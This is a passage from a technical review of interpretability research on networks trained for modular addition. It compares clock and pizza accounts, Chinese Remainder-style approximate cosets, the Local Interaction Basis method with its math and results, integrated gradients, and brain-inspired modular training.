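They traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Neurons with frequency 12 also contain frequency 24, and neurons with frequency 22 contain frequency 15, which gives the same cosine as 44 when the modulus is 59. Across all the seeds, about 84% of neurons had their second-strongest wave at the doubled frequency. This wave adds a term to the score:

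−β cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), where β is a positive constant

When *a* and *b* are opposite each other, cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)) is −1 and the term favours the right answer exactly when the pizza score is zero. When they are close together, the term reduces a score that is already high. With β at 0.42, for example, the factor in front of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) ranges from 0.42 to 0.72, whereas the pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. The scores then depend much less on the difference between the inputs, so a network that only averages its inputs can produce output that looks like the clock's.

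Zhong and colleagues had already noticed circles at these frequencies and called them accompanying pizzas. They judged these circles unimportant because the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy and the accompanying ones 16.7%. Both findings can be right, because the extra waves seldom change which answer has the highest score but do change the scores.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out the same general plan, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem allows a calculation with a large modulus to be split into calculations with smaller ones. For example, to add 50 and 51 modulo 91, one can work with 7 and 13, the factors of 91. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2, which add up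 to 3. Divided by 13, they leave remainders of 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 modulo 13. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

A prime modulus has no smaller factors that would sort numbers into exact groups by remainder, but waves can sort them approximately. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers. It has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18, so a neuron with this wave responds to the remainder on division by 6. With a modulus of 67, each step of six shifts the wave by only 1/67 of a cycle, so the neuron responds nearly alike to 0, 6 and 12 and gradually less to numbers further along. Mathematicians call a set of numbers with the same remainder a coset, and McCracken and colleagues call these looser groups approximate cosets. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one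 such group, and the right answer is the number that fits every group well. The earlier example with frequencies 36, 38 and 49 can be read in the same way.

They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose the right answer must score higher than every other answer by a tenth of the top score. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for an even chance of success, and six are enough for a 90% chance. For a modulus of one million, 12 are enough for an even chance.

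The proof does not explain why trained networks use so few frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all of the roughly *n*/2 possible frequencies for a modulus *n*. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and they say they don't know why.

Their evidence comes from ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency, and replacing neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy in most of the settings they tried. This is strong evidence for the waves but weaker evidence for the plan built on them, because their theorem shows that any first-layer neuron with such a wave is active on an approximate coset. Finding approximate cosets therefore adds little once the waves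 are known. A better test is whether networks favour exact cosets when the modulus allows them, and with a modulus of 66 they did favour frequencies that share a factor with 66. By design, the plan does not specify how a network combines the waves, which is where clock and pizza differ.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined that point in December 2025 and concluded that the two are the same mechanism. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at the shape formed by each group's pre-ReLU inputs over all pairs of numbers. A pure clock would produce a circle. If the waves in *a* and *b* have the same phase in every neuron, the points fill a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions.

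They applied PCA to two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of clock and pizza. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs clustered where *a* and *b* are equal. By a statistical measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were at least 0.17 from networks that receive the two embeddings side by side and form a torus. They also counted the holes in each shape in networks with one to three layers, and again the two kinds of attention gave nearly the same results.

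These tests are good evidence for a shared first layer, but weaker evidence for the stronger claim that there is only one algorithm. The differences between the two kinds of attention were small but statistically significant, and gradient symmetry still separated them clearly on average, though not in every case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity, which gives some first-layer neurons an extra wave in *a*+*b*. PCA can easily miss such a wave, because a component with less than 1% of the variance may still affect the output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used only the modulus 59, and they trained on a far larger share of the pairs (90%) and with much less weight decay than Nanda and colleagues did.

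A workshop abstract from the same group, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), describes the networks in a way both sides could accept. It reports that both kinds of network have pizza neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in later layers and in the logits. If so, "clock" and "pizza" mostly name different stages of one calculation, and the type of attention affects how early the second stage begins.

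### The same dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement concerns networks that learn to combine permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and the order in which they are combined matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such a network uses group representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. This extends the clock algorithm, since adding angles is the same as multiplying rotation matrices. Performance fell when they removed the parts predicted by their account, but not when they removed the rest. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and found that neurons respond to cosets, which here are sets of permutations related through a smaller group.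 Many neurons had nearly the same value for every permutation in a set. McCracken and colleagues favor the coset account, which resembles their own, but they did not test any groups between the modular addition and permutation groups. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because any function on a group can be written in terms of the group's representations, just as any grid of numbers can be written as a sum of waves. A description in these terms can therefore fit the activations very well even if the network never multiplies the matrices.

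### Features that change after the loss has flattened

The known answer applies only to a network that has finished learning, and a flat training loss does not show that it has. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31 and examined a stretch of 7,500 updates chosen in advance. Throughout that stretch, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

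The hidden features changed over the same period. The share of their variance that depended only on the sum *a*+*b* rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even an ideal network of a closely related type reaches only 0.4, because its neurons also produce waves in *a*−*b*, 2*a* and 2*b*. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. It reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the features were good enough to solve the task well before the network used them properly.

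Their training method moves the weights a fixed distance at each step, however small the gradient is, so a network may change less on a plateau under ordinary training. But Nanda and colleagues had already seen waves form under ordinary training while the loss was nearly flat. Accuracy on unseen pairs is a safer guide than training loss to whether a network is ready for testing feature-finding methods.

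### What can count as a right answer

The accounts agree that a network that solves the task this way represents numbers as waves, that most of its neurons have one main frequency, and that its logits contain waves in *a*+*b*−*c* at the key frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity and lists seven earlier studies that found it. A network with a learned embedding usually has only a few key frequencies. A researcher can therefore find these frequencies in a given network, confirm by ablation that the network depends on them, and check whether a method recovers each one and keeps it separate from the others.

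The number of neurons involved can vary without changing the answer. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed how strongly the training signal reached each neuron and found the same wave-based algorithm spread over the equivalent of 154 to 254 of a layer's 256 neurons. A method should not score lower because it assigns a frequency to more or fewer neurons than a published account does.

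The accounts disagree about where the network combines *a* with *b* and how much its scores depend on *a* − *b*, which affects what a correct feature looks like. In the pizza algorithm, the feature that encodes the sum is cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|. The Fourier labels described earlier would assign about 81% of this feature's variance to frequency *k*, and most of the rest to separate waves in *a* and *b* at frequency 2*k*. A method that recovered the feature perfectly would therefore fail a test that required 95% of the variance to be at one frequency.

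Doubled frequencies cause a similar problem. The network in the earlier example has key frequencies 36, 38 and 49. A direction at frequency 41 could be a mistake, or it could be the extra wave that Yip and colleagues described, because 41 gives the same cosine as 72, which is twice 36. To find out which, a researcher would have to remove that wave and see whether the logits change for pairs on opposite sides of the circle.

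## How does the Local Interaction Basis work, and how did it do on modular addition?

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) represents each layer's activations along new directions, ranked by how much the activations vary along them and how strongly they affect the next layer. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the method in May 2024. On modular addition, Bushnaq and colleagues found that LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions the network doesn't use, and described the attention layer with fewer connections. But in four of their five networks, LIB's features were no closer to single frequencies than PCA's.

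### Weights that make no difference

Suppose that the second neuron in some layer always has exactly twice the activation of the first. A neuron in the next layer multiplies the two activations by 3 and 1 and adds the results, so it receives five times the first activation. Weights of 1 and 2, or 5 and 0, would give the same total. The network behaves the same whichever pair training finds, so the particular values 3 and 1 are accidental and don't help explain its behaviour.

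A network with this kind of freedom in its weights is degenerate. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) set out the theory behind LIB in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and suggest that degeneracy is a central problem in working out what a network computes. They describe two other sources of degeneracy. If no later layer responds to some direction in a layer's activations, the weights that feed that direction can take any value. And if two ReLU neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs, many different choices of weights produce the same output. LIB removes directions that are redundant or have no effect, but it does nothing about neurons that switch on together.

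Singular learning theory, which builds on Sumio Watanabe's work, also gives a reason to expect a lot of degeneracy in trained networks. It predicts that training favours degenerate solutions and that these generalise better to new data. The prediction applies directly only to networks that have reached the lowest possible loss, and real networks usually stop short of it. For example, removing parts of the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied lowers its loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues therefore sketch a version of the theory that treats two networks as the same if they differ only by a small amount of noise.

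To turn this into a practical method, the researchers needed to know which changes to the weights don't affect the output. The exact calculation involves every pair of weights in the network. They simplified it by assuming that activations and gradients are statistically independent, and that each layer can be treated separately. The calculation then needs only two matrices per layer, one for how the activations vary together and one for how the gradients do. They call these assumptions strong, though other researchers had used them with some success. A later method, described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), also draws on research into degeneracy, but it looks for directions among a network's weights instead of its activations.

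### Building the basis

LIB processes one layer at a time, in five steps.

1. Subtract from each activation its average over the training inputs.

2. Find the PCA directions and drop any along which the activations don't vary. Divide the activations along each remaining direction by their standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1. This is called whitening.

3. For every training input, calculate how much each feature in the next layer changes per small step along each whitened direction. These numbers are gradients. Collect them in one long table, with a column for each direction and a row for each next-layer feature on each input.

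4. Find the singular vectors of this table. The first is the direction in which a small step changes the next layer's features most, measured by the average squared change. The second is the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

5. Drop the directions that have no effect on the next layer, and multiply each of the others by the size of its effect.

Step 3 requires the next layer's features, so the method starts at the output and works backwards. In the last layer, it uses the centred PCA directions without rescaling them. For each earlier layer, step 5 has already scaled the next layer's features by importance, so a direction that feeds only an unimportant feature gets small gradients and ranks low too.

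The five steps combine into a single matrix *C*, which turns a layer's activations *f* into its LIB features *Cf*:

*C* = √Λ *V* (√*D*)⁺ *U* *H*

The steps run from right to left. *H* subtracts the averages, and *U* rotates the result to the PCA directions. *D* is a diagonal matrix of the variances along those directions. The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which divides by the standard deviation where there is some variance and gives zero where there is none. *V* rotates the whitened activations to the singular vectors, and √Λ scales them by their effect. Both *V* and Λ come from a matrix *M* whose entry for directions *j* and *k* is

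*M*ⱼₖ = average over inputs of Σᵢ (∂*g*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ)(∂*g*ᵢ/∂*u*ₖ)

where *u* stands for the whitened activations and *g* for the next layer's LIB features. The rows of *V* are the eigenvectors of *M*, and Λ holds the eigenvalues.

The original variances still affect the gradients after whitening. If the activations have a standard deviation of *s* along a direction, and a next-layer feature changes by *r* for each unit along it, then the feature changes by *s* × *r* for each whitened unit. A direction therefore ranks high only if the activations vary along it and the next layer responds to that variation.

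Whitening also makes the result independent of how the network stores its activations. Doubling one neuron's activations and halving the weights applied to them would leave the network's output unchanged but could change the PCA directions. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues prove that any such change, including a rotation or a shear, leaves the features found by an earlier version of LIB unchanged, apart from their signs and the choice among equally influential directions. Their argument relies on the whitening step, which LIB also uses. The earlier version took gradients of the network's final output, and its last step divided the features by their effect, whereas LIB multiplies them by it.

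In a real network, an unused direction is more likely to stay in the basis, with a tiny scale and a place near the bottom of the ranking, than to be dropped. By default, the code removes a PCA direction only if its variance is below 10⁻¹⁵, and training leaves some noise almost everywhere.

### A two-dimensional example

The two-neuron layer from the beginning of the report stores animal strength, *a*, along (0.6, 0.8) and brightness, *b*, along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose both have average zero and variance 5, with a covariance of 4 because bright photographs tend to show animals. The next layer has a single feature, which equals 2*a*, so brightness does not affect it.

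The activations vary most along PCA's first direction, (*a* + *b*)/√2, with a variance of 9. The second direction is (*a* − *b*)/√2, with a variance of 1. PCA keeps both, and each is an equal mixture of animal strength and brightness. Ablation would not reveal this mixing, because removing either direction changes the next layer's feature.

LIB starts from the same two directions and divides by their standard deviations, 3 and 1. This gives the whitened coordinates *p* = (*a* + *b*)/(3√2) and *q* = (*a* − *b*)/√2. In these coordinates,

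2*a* = 3√2 *p* + √2 *q*

The gradients are therefore 3√2 along *p* and √2 along *q*, for every input. The singular vector goes three steps along *p* for each step along *q*, and the size of its effect is √(18 + 2), or about 4.47. A step at right angles to it doesn't change the next layer, so LIB drops that direction. After scaling, the one remaining feature is 2*a*. A photograph with animal strength 5 and brightness 5 has activations (7, 1). PCA rewrites these as 7.07 and 0, and LIB rewrites them as 10.

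LIB drops the direction proportional to *b* − 0.8*a*, which is the part of brightness that can't be predicted from animal strength. LIB doesn't need to represent brightness itself, because nothing later in this network uses it.

The example works out neatly because the next layer is linear. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues prove that in a purely linear network, each LIB feature connects to at most one feature in the next layer, which is as sparse as the connections can be. This guarantee does not hold with ReLU. A neuron that is off has zero gradient, so the best directions differ between inputs, and the singular vectors are a compromise between them. For any one input, the singular vectors of its own gradients would give the sparsest connections. Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that a single set of directions for the whole dataset would come close, but say they have not proved it.

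### No more features than dimensions

LIB only rotates, stretches and drops directions, so it can't return more features than the layer has dimensions. It therefore assumes that the features don't outnumber the dimensions. If a network stores features in superposition, some of them must overlap, and LIB can't separate them all.

In their own summary, Bushnaq and colleagues say they wanted to begin with the simplest version of the theory and to bet on a different idea from the rest of the field, where sparse autoencoders were already attracting attention. The assumption looks safe for modular addition, because a network with five key frequencies needs ten waves just before its output, and the layer has 128 dimensions. The same assumption may be why the method did poorly on language models.

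### Measuring connections with integrated gradients

After finding the features in each layer, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an interaction graph with the features as nodes. The thickness of an edge shows how strongly a feature in one layer influences a feature in the next. A transformer's residual stream carries information past the attention heads and neurons, so they include the stream in every layer. Otherwise, the graph would miss some of the influence between features.

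They measure influence with integrated gradients, a method that began in economics as a way of sharing out costs. It moves all the activations in a layer from zero to their actual values in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way. The influence of feature *j* on feature *i* for input *x* is then

*A*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = *f*ⱼ(*x*) × ∫ (∂*F*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ at *z* = α*f*(*x*)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

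where *F*ᵢ is the function that computes feature *i* from the layer before.

Averaging the gradient matters when a layer multiplies its inputs, as attention does in the clock algorithm. Suppose a feature is the product of two earlier ones with activations 3 and 4, so its value is 12. The gradient with respect to the first rises from 0 to 4 along the line, with an average of 2, so the first feature's attribution is 3 × 2 = 6. The second's is also 6, and the two add up to 12. With ablation, setting either activation to zero would remove the whole 12, so the two effects would add up to 24.

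Averaging is unnecessary with ReLU layers. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite the bias terms as weights on a constant input. Multiplying all the inputs by the same positive number then leaves the same neurons switched on, so the gradient is the same all along the line.

Bushnaq, Mendel, Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, defend the method more formally. They start with four conditions. The influences on a feature should add up to its value, as in the example, and a feature that has no effect should get zero. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same numbers, and the influences on a weighted sum should be the weighted sum of the influences. Only methods that average the gradient along some path meet these four conditions. The fifth condition is that if the coordinates are rotated so that one axis points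 exactly along the activations, that axis should get all the credit. They sketch a proof that only the straight path satisfies all five.

The method still depends on where the path starts. It could start at zero or at the average activations, and the post acknowledges having no principled way to choose. If it starts at the average, the influences no longer add up across layers, because a layer's average activations usually differ from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average. The choice of starting point also affects explanations of image classifiers, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses as a case study.

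Researchers also have to combine the values from many inputs into one edge. A plain average can hide a strong connection. If feature *j* raises feature *i* by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average influence is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues use the root mean square instead:

*E*ᵢⱼ = √(average over inputs of *A*ᵢⱼ(*x*)²)

In this case it gives 2. The combined values no longer add up to the feature's value, so the edges lose the property that the post uses to defend the method.

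A commenter on the post doubted that influences need to add up, and saw no reason to care about gradients near the starting point. One reply was that the graphs needed only a reasonable way to tell strong connections from weak ones. Ablation can check whether the edges meet that lower standard. It could also have supplied the edges, but with more computation. Between two layers with 128 features each, there are 16,384 pairs to ablate, while integrated gradients need about 128 backward passes for each point on the line.

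### Removing connections and grouping features

To ablate the edge from feature *j* to feature *i*, Bushnaq and colleagues compute the next layer twice, once with *j* set to zero and once with *j* unchanged. They take the value of *i* from the first run and the values of all the other features in that layer from the second, then run the rest of the network on the combined values. Because the features are centred, setting *j* to zero sets it to its average.

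They measure how sparse the connections are by sorting the edges between two layers by size, removing as many as they can from the smallest up, and counting how many must stay to keep test accuracy above 99.9%. There are about 8,900 test pairs, so the pruned network can get at most eight wrong. This method can overstate how many edges a basis needs, because keeping a small but essential edge means keeping every larger edge too. A low count therefore depends on how well the integrated gradients rank the edges, as well as on a good choice of features.

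They also look for modules, which are groups of features connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the graph. In an addition network, each key frequency might form its own module. The search starts by replacing each edge *E* with log(*E*/ε), where ε is the smallest edge that the network needs for high accuracy. On this scale, an edge 100 times larger than ε counts twice as much as one 10 times larger. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues derived the logarithm from a rough calculation of how much a connection between two modules restricts the weights inside them, and they recommend it only as a starting guess.

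An existing program, the Leiden algorithm, then looks for the grouping with the highest score

*Q* = (1/2*m*) × Σ (*w*ᵢⱼ − γ*k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*)

The sum covers pairs of features in the same module. *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between features *i* and *j* on the logarithmic scale, *k*ᵢ is the total strength of feature *i*'s edges, and *m* is the total strength of all edges in the graph. The subtracted term is roughly the strength expected between two features if the edges were placed at random. The researcher sets γ, which is normally 1. A lower value reduces the subtracted term and tends to produce fewer, larger modules.

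### Directions that later layers ignore

The five addition networks had the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated LIB and PCA from the 30% of pairs used for training, at three places in each network: after the embedding, after the attention layer, and just before the final matrix that produces the logits.

Bushnaq and colleagues first measured whether the features matter to later layers. Just before the final matrix, PCA returned many features with no connection to the output in all five networks, and LIB did not. They point out that PCA's failure is in some sense trivial, because the final matrix ignores some directions and someone using PCA could avoid them by applying it after the matrix.

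The middle layer is a fairer test because it has no such easy fix. After the attention layer, the residual stream may still hold information that the neurons and the output never use. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many of the first 25 features of each basis in each network had incoming but no outgoing edges. They report around 14 for PCA and 3 for LIB, though they list 15 PCA features. The table uses their list and also includes their results for single frequencies.

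| Seed | Unused features, LIB | Unused features, PCA | Single-frequency features, LIB | Single-frequency features, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 15 | 74 | 68 |

LIB had fewer unused features in all five networks, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual seed. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen about 1 time in 32. But the researchers counted by eye, and they expected some false positives.

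The comparison also favours LIB by design. LIB ranks features by their influence on the next layer, while PCA ranks them by variance alone, so unused features should rarely be among LIB's first 25. The result confirms that LIB works as intended and that these networks contain enough unused variation for this difference to matter. Even with PCA, 110 of the 125 features passed the test.

### Features with a single frequency

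The second measure was how much of a feature's variance comes from a single wave, or Fourier term. Bushnaq and colleagues took the top ten features at each of the three places in each network and counted those with more than 90% of their variance in one term. Across the five networks, LIB had 74 such features out of 150 and PCA had 68.

The whole difference comes from seed 4, where LIB had 13 and PCA had 5. In the other four networks combined, LIB had 61 and PCA had 63. When Bushnaq and colleagues looked at each place separately, they found an advantage for LIB only after the embedding, and this was also due to seed 4. They concluded that LIB features are not clearly more monosemantic than PCA features.

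The paper doesn't explain the odd result. Two or more frequencies in that network's embedding may have had nearly the same variance, in which case PCA could have returned mixtures of them. LIB could still have separated them if the next layer responded to them by different amounts. Nobody has checked whether this happened. LIB would have the same problem with waves that influence the next layer equally, so it wouldn't always do better than PCA.

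A good basis can also have a low count. Before the attention layer, each feature should have a single frequency, because multiplying waves of different frequencies produces terms that don't help with addition. There is less reason to expect this just before the output, because the final matrix can read the ten waves of a five-frequency network equally well from ten mixtures of them. These harmless mixtures count as failures when all three places are combined. Features of the pizza algorithm would lower the count too, since even perfect ones fall short of 90%.

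The count also doesn't show which frequencies the features represent. A basis could have many pure features and still miss one of the key frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues label the frequencies on their graphs, so a reader can look for missing ones, but they don't give a score for how many are missing.

### How many connections the network needs

Bushnaq and colleagues next measured sparsity. They first removed whole features and found that LIB usually needed slightly fewer than PCA to keep accuracy above 99.9%, although this depended heavily on the seed. In their main comparison, which used edges, LIB needed fewer than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks. Across the layer of neurons, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two.

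They call the attention result tentative evidence for LIB, which seems about right for five networks. The neuron result is no evidence either way, because if the two methods were equally good, LIB would still do better on at least this many of the five networks half the time.

Both methods can describe these networks with few connections. For seed 0, LIB needed 133 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the neurons, less than 1% of the roughly 16,000 possible edges in each case. An alternative that measures influence on the final output instead of the next layer needed 131 and 82. Bushnaq and colleagues found the two versions similar and chose LIB because it takes less computing power.

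Accuracy is a lenient test here because it may not change even when a whole frequency is missing. A pruned network that still answers 99.9% of the pairs correctly may therefore have lost connections that the original used. Other accuracy thresholds gave similar results, but a threshold on the loss would have tested more directly whether such connections were lost.

### Modules that match the frequencies

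In the paper's best-known figure, the modules of a LIB graph largely correspond to the network's main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. Each frequency has its own group of features running from the embedding to the output, which is roughly what one would expect from the clock algorithm.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this network because it was the simplest of the five and LIB worked particularly well on it. They also set γ to 0.5 instead of the usual 1. The modules were less clear-cut in the other networks, and the researchers concluded that their module-finding method does not work reliably.

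The picture shows that such a grouping is possible, but someone studying an unfamiliar network could not have found it the same way. They would have no frequency labels to use in deciding which network to trust or when γ was right.

### How far the results support "more interpretable"

Bushnaq and colleagues write in their conclusion that LIB gives "more interpretable and more sparsely-interacting representations" than PCA on toy models, meaning the addition transformer and the image classifier. But at the start of their results, they describe LIB features as "about as interpretable as PCA features" and cite the addition experiments as part of the evidence. The second description fits the numbers better. They used single-frequency features as a proxy for interpretability on this task, and by that measure LIB did no better than PCA in four of the five networks.

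The claim about sparser connections holds for the attention layer but not for the neurons. In their list of main findings, Bushnaq and colleagues claim sparser connections for the image classifier and for most layers of the language models, but not for modular addition. The image classifier gave clearer results in LIB's favour, so the broader wording in the conclusion may be based mostly on those results.

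Other descriptions of the work make even stronger claims. Bushnaq and colleagues write in their summary that the basis for toy models "contains only computationally-relevant features", although they counted three in the addition networks that appeared irrelevant. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues describe the toy-model results as sparse, modular and interpretable. For modular addition, "modular" applies to the selected network, and the paper reporting the experiments says the modules were unreliable.

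We can see this difference between the claims and the results because we already know how the network does modular addition. LIB's clearest successes on this task came from counting unused features and ablating edges, which can be done in a network that nobody understands. Counting single-frequency features or checking whether a module corresponds to a frequency requires knowing that the network computes with waves. Without that knowledge, Bushnaq and colleagues could have reported a basis with fewer unused directions and fewer connections across attention, and a reader might reasonably have assumed that its features were also easier to understand.

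The known answer could also have made the test of unused features stricter. Bushnaq and colleagues judged relevance only from the edges in their graphs, which come from the same kind of gradients that LIB uses to choose its features. A more independent test would have used a frequency like the unused sixth one in Nanda and colleagues' embedding. A method that ranks directions by influence should put that frequency near the bottom, while PCA should rank it by its variance.

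## How have other methods done on modular addition?

Results from other methods on modular addition are few and mixed. Liu, Gan and Tegmark changed how the network trains, which made its circles visible in individual neurons. A later study tried a penalty that worked well on a small language model but failed on the addition network. Nobody seems to have published tests of plain sparse autoencoders, or of methods that decompose a network's weights, on this task, although we can work out what would make it difficult for each.

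### A network trained to be readable

In a brain, long connections use more energy, take up more space and delay signals more than short ones. Connection length has no such effects in an artificial network. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the loss, so nothing in ordinary training keeps related neurons together. Liu and colleagues add a penalty for long connections in a method called brain-inspired modular training.

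They lay the network out on a plane, with each layer as a row. If *x* and *x*′ are the positions of two neurons along their rows, measured from 0 to 1, the connection between them has length

*d* = *A*|*x* − *x*′| + *h*

where *A* is the width of the rows and *h* is the distance between them. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ(Σ *d*|*w*| + Σ *h*|*b*|)

where the sums cover all the weights *w* and biases *b*. If *A* is zero, all connections have the same length and the penalty only favours having few of them. In the addition experiment, *A* was 2 and *h* was 0.5, so a weight that crosses the full width of the network costs five times as much as an equal weight between neurons directly opposite each other.

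Gradual changes to the weights can leave a neuron stuck far from the neurons it works with. Every 200 steps, the method therefore tries swapping each of the 30 neurons in each layer with the largest total weights with another neuron in its row, and keeps the swap if it lowers the cost. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs. It reached 100% accuracy both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, its remaining connections formed a tree with three separate branches, or modules. In two of them, the embeddings of the 59 numbers form a circle, and in the third they form a bow tie in three dimensions. Nanda and colleagues needed a Fourier transform to find such waves, but here plotting one neuron against another is enough. Liu and colleagues think this is because the penalty also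 applies to the embeddings and so favours using few neurons for each number.

Removing one module reduced accuracy to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module, while guessing would give 1.7%. These large drops fit better with scores that add up across frequencies, as in the clock algorithm, than with the majority vote to which Liu and colleagues compare the modules. A majority vote changes little when one voter is removed if the voters are usually right. With one module removed, exact waves would still give the right answer the highest score, so the modules must also make errors that the others normally outweigh.

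The details vary a lot between runs. Noise of about one millionth in the starting weights changed the connections to the output, although the modules stayed in mostly the same places. Different seeds produced different numbers of modules. The number was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues take as support for voting, but this is weak evidence.

Liu and colleagues' experiment with permutations of four objects shows why a clear picture still needs checking. The trained network had nine active embedding neurons, the same as the number of entries in the 3 × 3 matrices that represent these permutations. This seemed to confirm the account by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, but the best linear formula they found for turning the matrices into the embeddings left 56% of the embeddings' squared size unexplained.

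### Why this is a different kind of test

PCA analyzes a network after training, whereas brain-inspired modular training adds a penalty during training and so produces a different network. The three modules it produced show that a network can add modulo 59 in a readable way, but not that an ordinarily trained network contains three such modules. The penalty could have changed how many frequencies the network uses or how it combines them, as changing the attention or weight decay can. The result therefore can't be compared directly with scores such as LIB's, which were measured on networks that weren't altered to suit the method.

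This matters less if the aim is to build readable networks from the start. The main question then is how much worse readable networks perform. On modular addition, accuracy did not fall. On two of the three formula-fitting tasks, the loss rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though it stayed small. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems, and they ask whether fine-tuning could make an existing language model more readable. Even if it could, the readable model might not work the way the original did.

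*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) changes the architecture instead. A bilinear layer multiplies weighted sums together, which is the operation that a network with ReLU has to approximate. The study trains networks to add modulo 97 and measures how widely their computation spreads over frequencies:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*u*,*v*) ln *P*(*u*,*v*)

where *P*(*u*,*v*) is the share of the power in the wave with frequency *u* in one input and *v* in the other. For exact addition, the power is equal at 97 pairs of frequencies, so *H* is ln 97, or about 4.57. A network that used five equally strong frequencies would have only ten such pairs, counting each frequency and its mirror image, and would score 2.30. It could still answer every question correctly. A score that rewards closeness to exact addition therefore measures something different from whether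 a method has found the few frequencies that a particular network uses.

### The follow-up on automated circuit discovery

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) asked whether networks trained with brain-inspired modular training are easier for an automatic method to analyse. The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, rather than modular addition. To find neurons that detect closed loops, the method runs the network on an 8 and then on a 3. It copies activations from the first run into the second, one at a time, and keeps the neurons whose activations best restore the output for the 8. It does the same for straight lines with pairs such as 4 and 9.

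For loops, the discovered circuit's outputs differed from the original network's by an average of 1.27 with brain-inspired training, 2.34 with a plain penalty on the size of the weights, and 8.94 with no penalty. For straight lines, the differences were 1.33, 1.38 and 7.12, and the gap between the first two was well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer connections, which the plain penalty also achieves. Networks with larger weights also tend to have larger outputs, so part of the unpenalised network's larger difference may only reflect the scale of its outputs.

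The training shortened the search only from 95.4 seconds to 93.8 for loops and from 86.5 to 84.5 for lines, though Nainani concludes that it significantly improves the efficiency of circuit discovery. The margins of error come from resampling images 50 times with only one trained network per method, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which Liu and colleagues had found to be large. The circuits also could not be checked against a known answer, because nobody had established that these networks recognise an 8 by its loops.

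### A penalty that worked on stories but not on addition

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads and rebuilds the activations of several layers at once, using one list of feature strengths for all of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is about features that feed the same neuron. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU neuron. Separately they would produce 3 and 0, but together they produce 1, so we can't find the neuron's output by adding the features' separate effects. The calculation is much easier if one feature provides nearly all of the input.

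The researchers therefore added a penalty to the crosscoder's training. For each neuron and each input, it leaves the largest contribution alone and penalises the others:

λ × average of |*u*ⱼ*r*ⱼₖ| over all features *j* except the leading one

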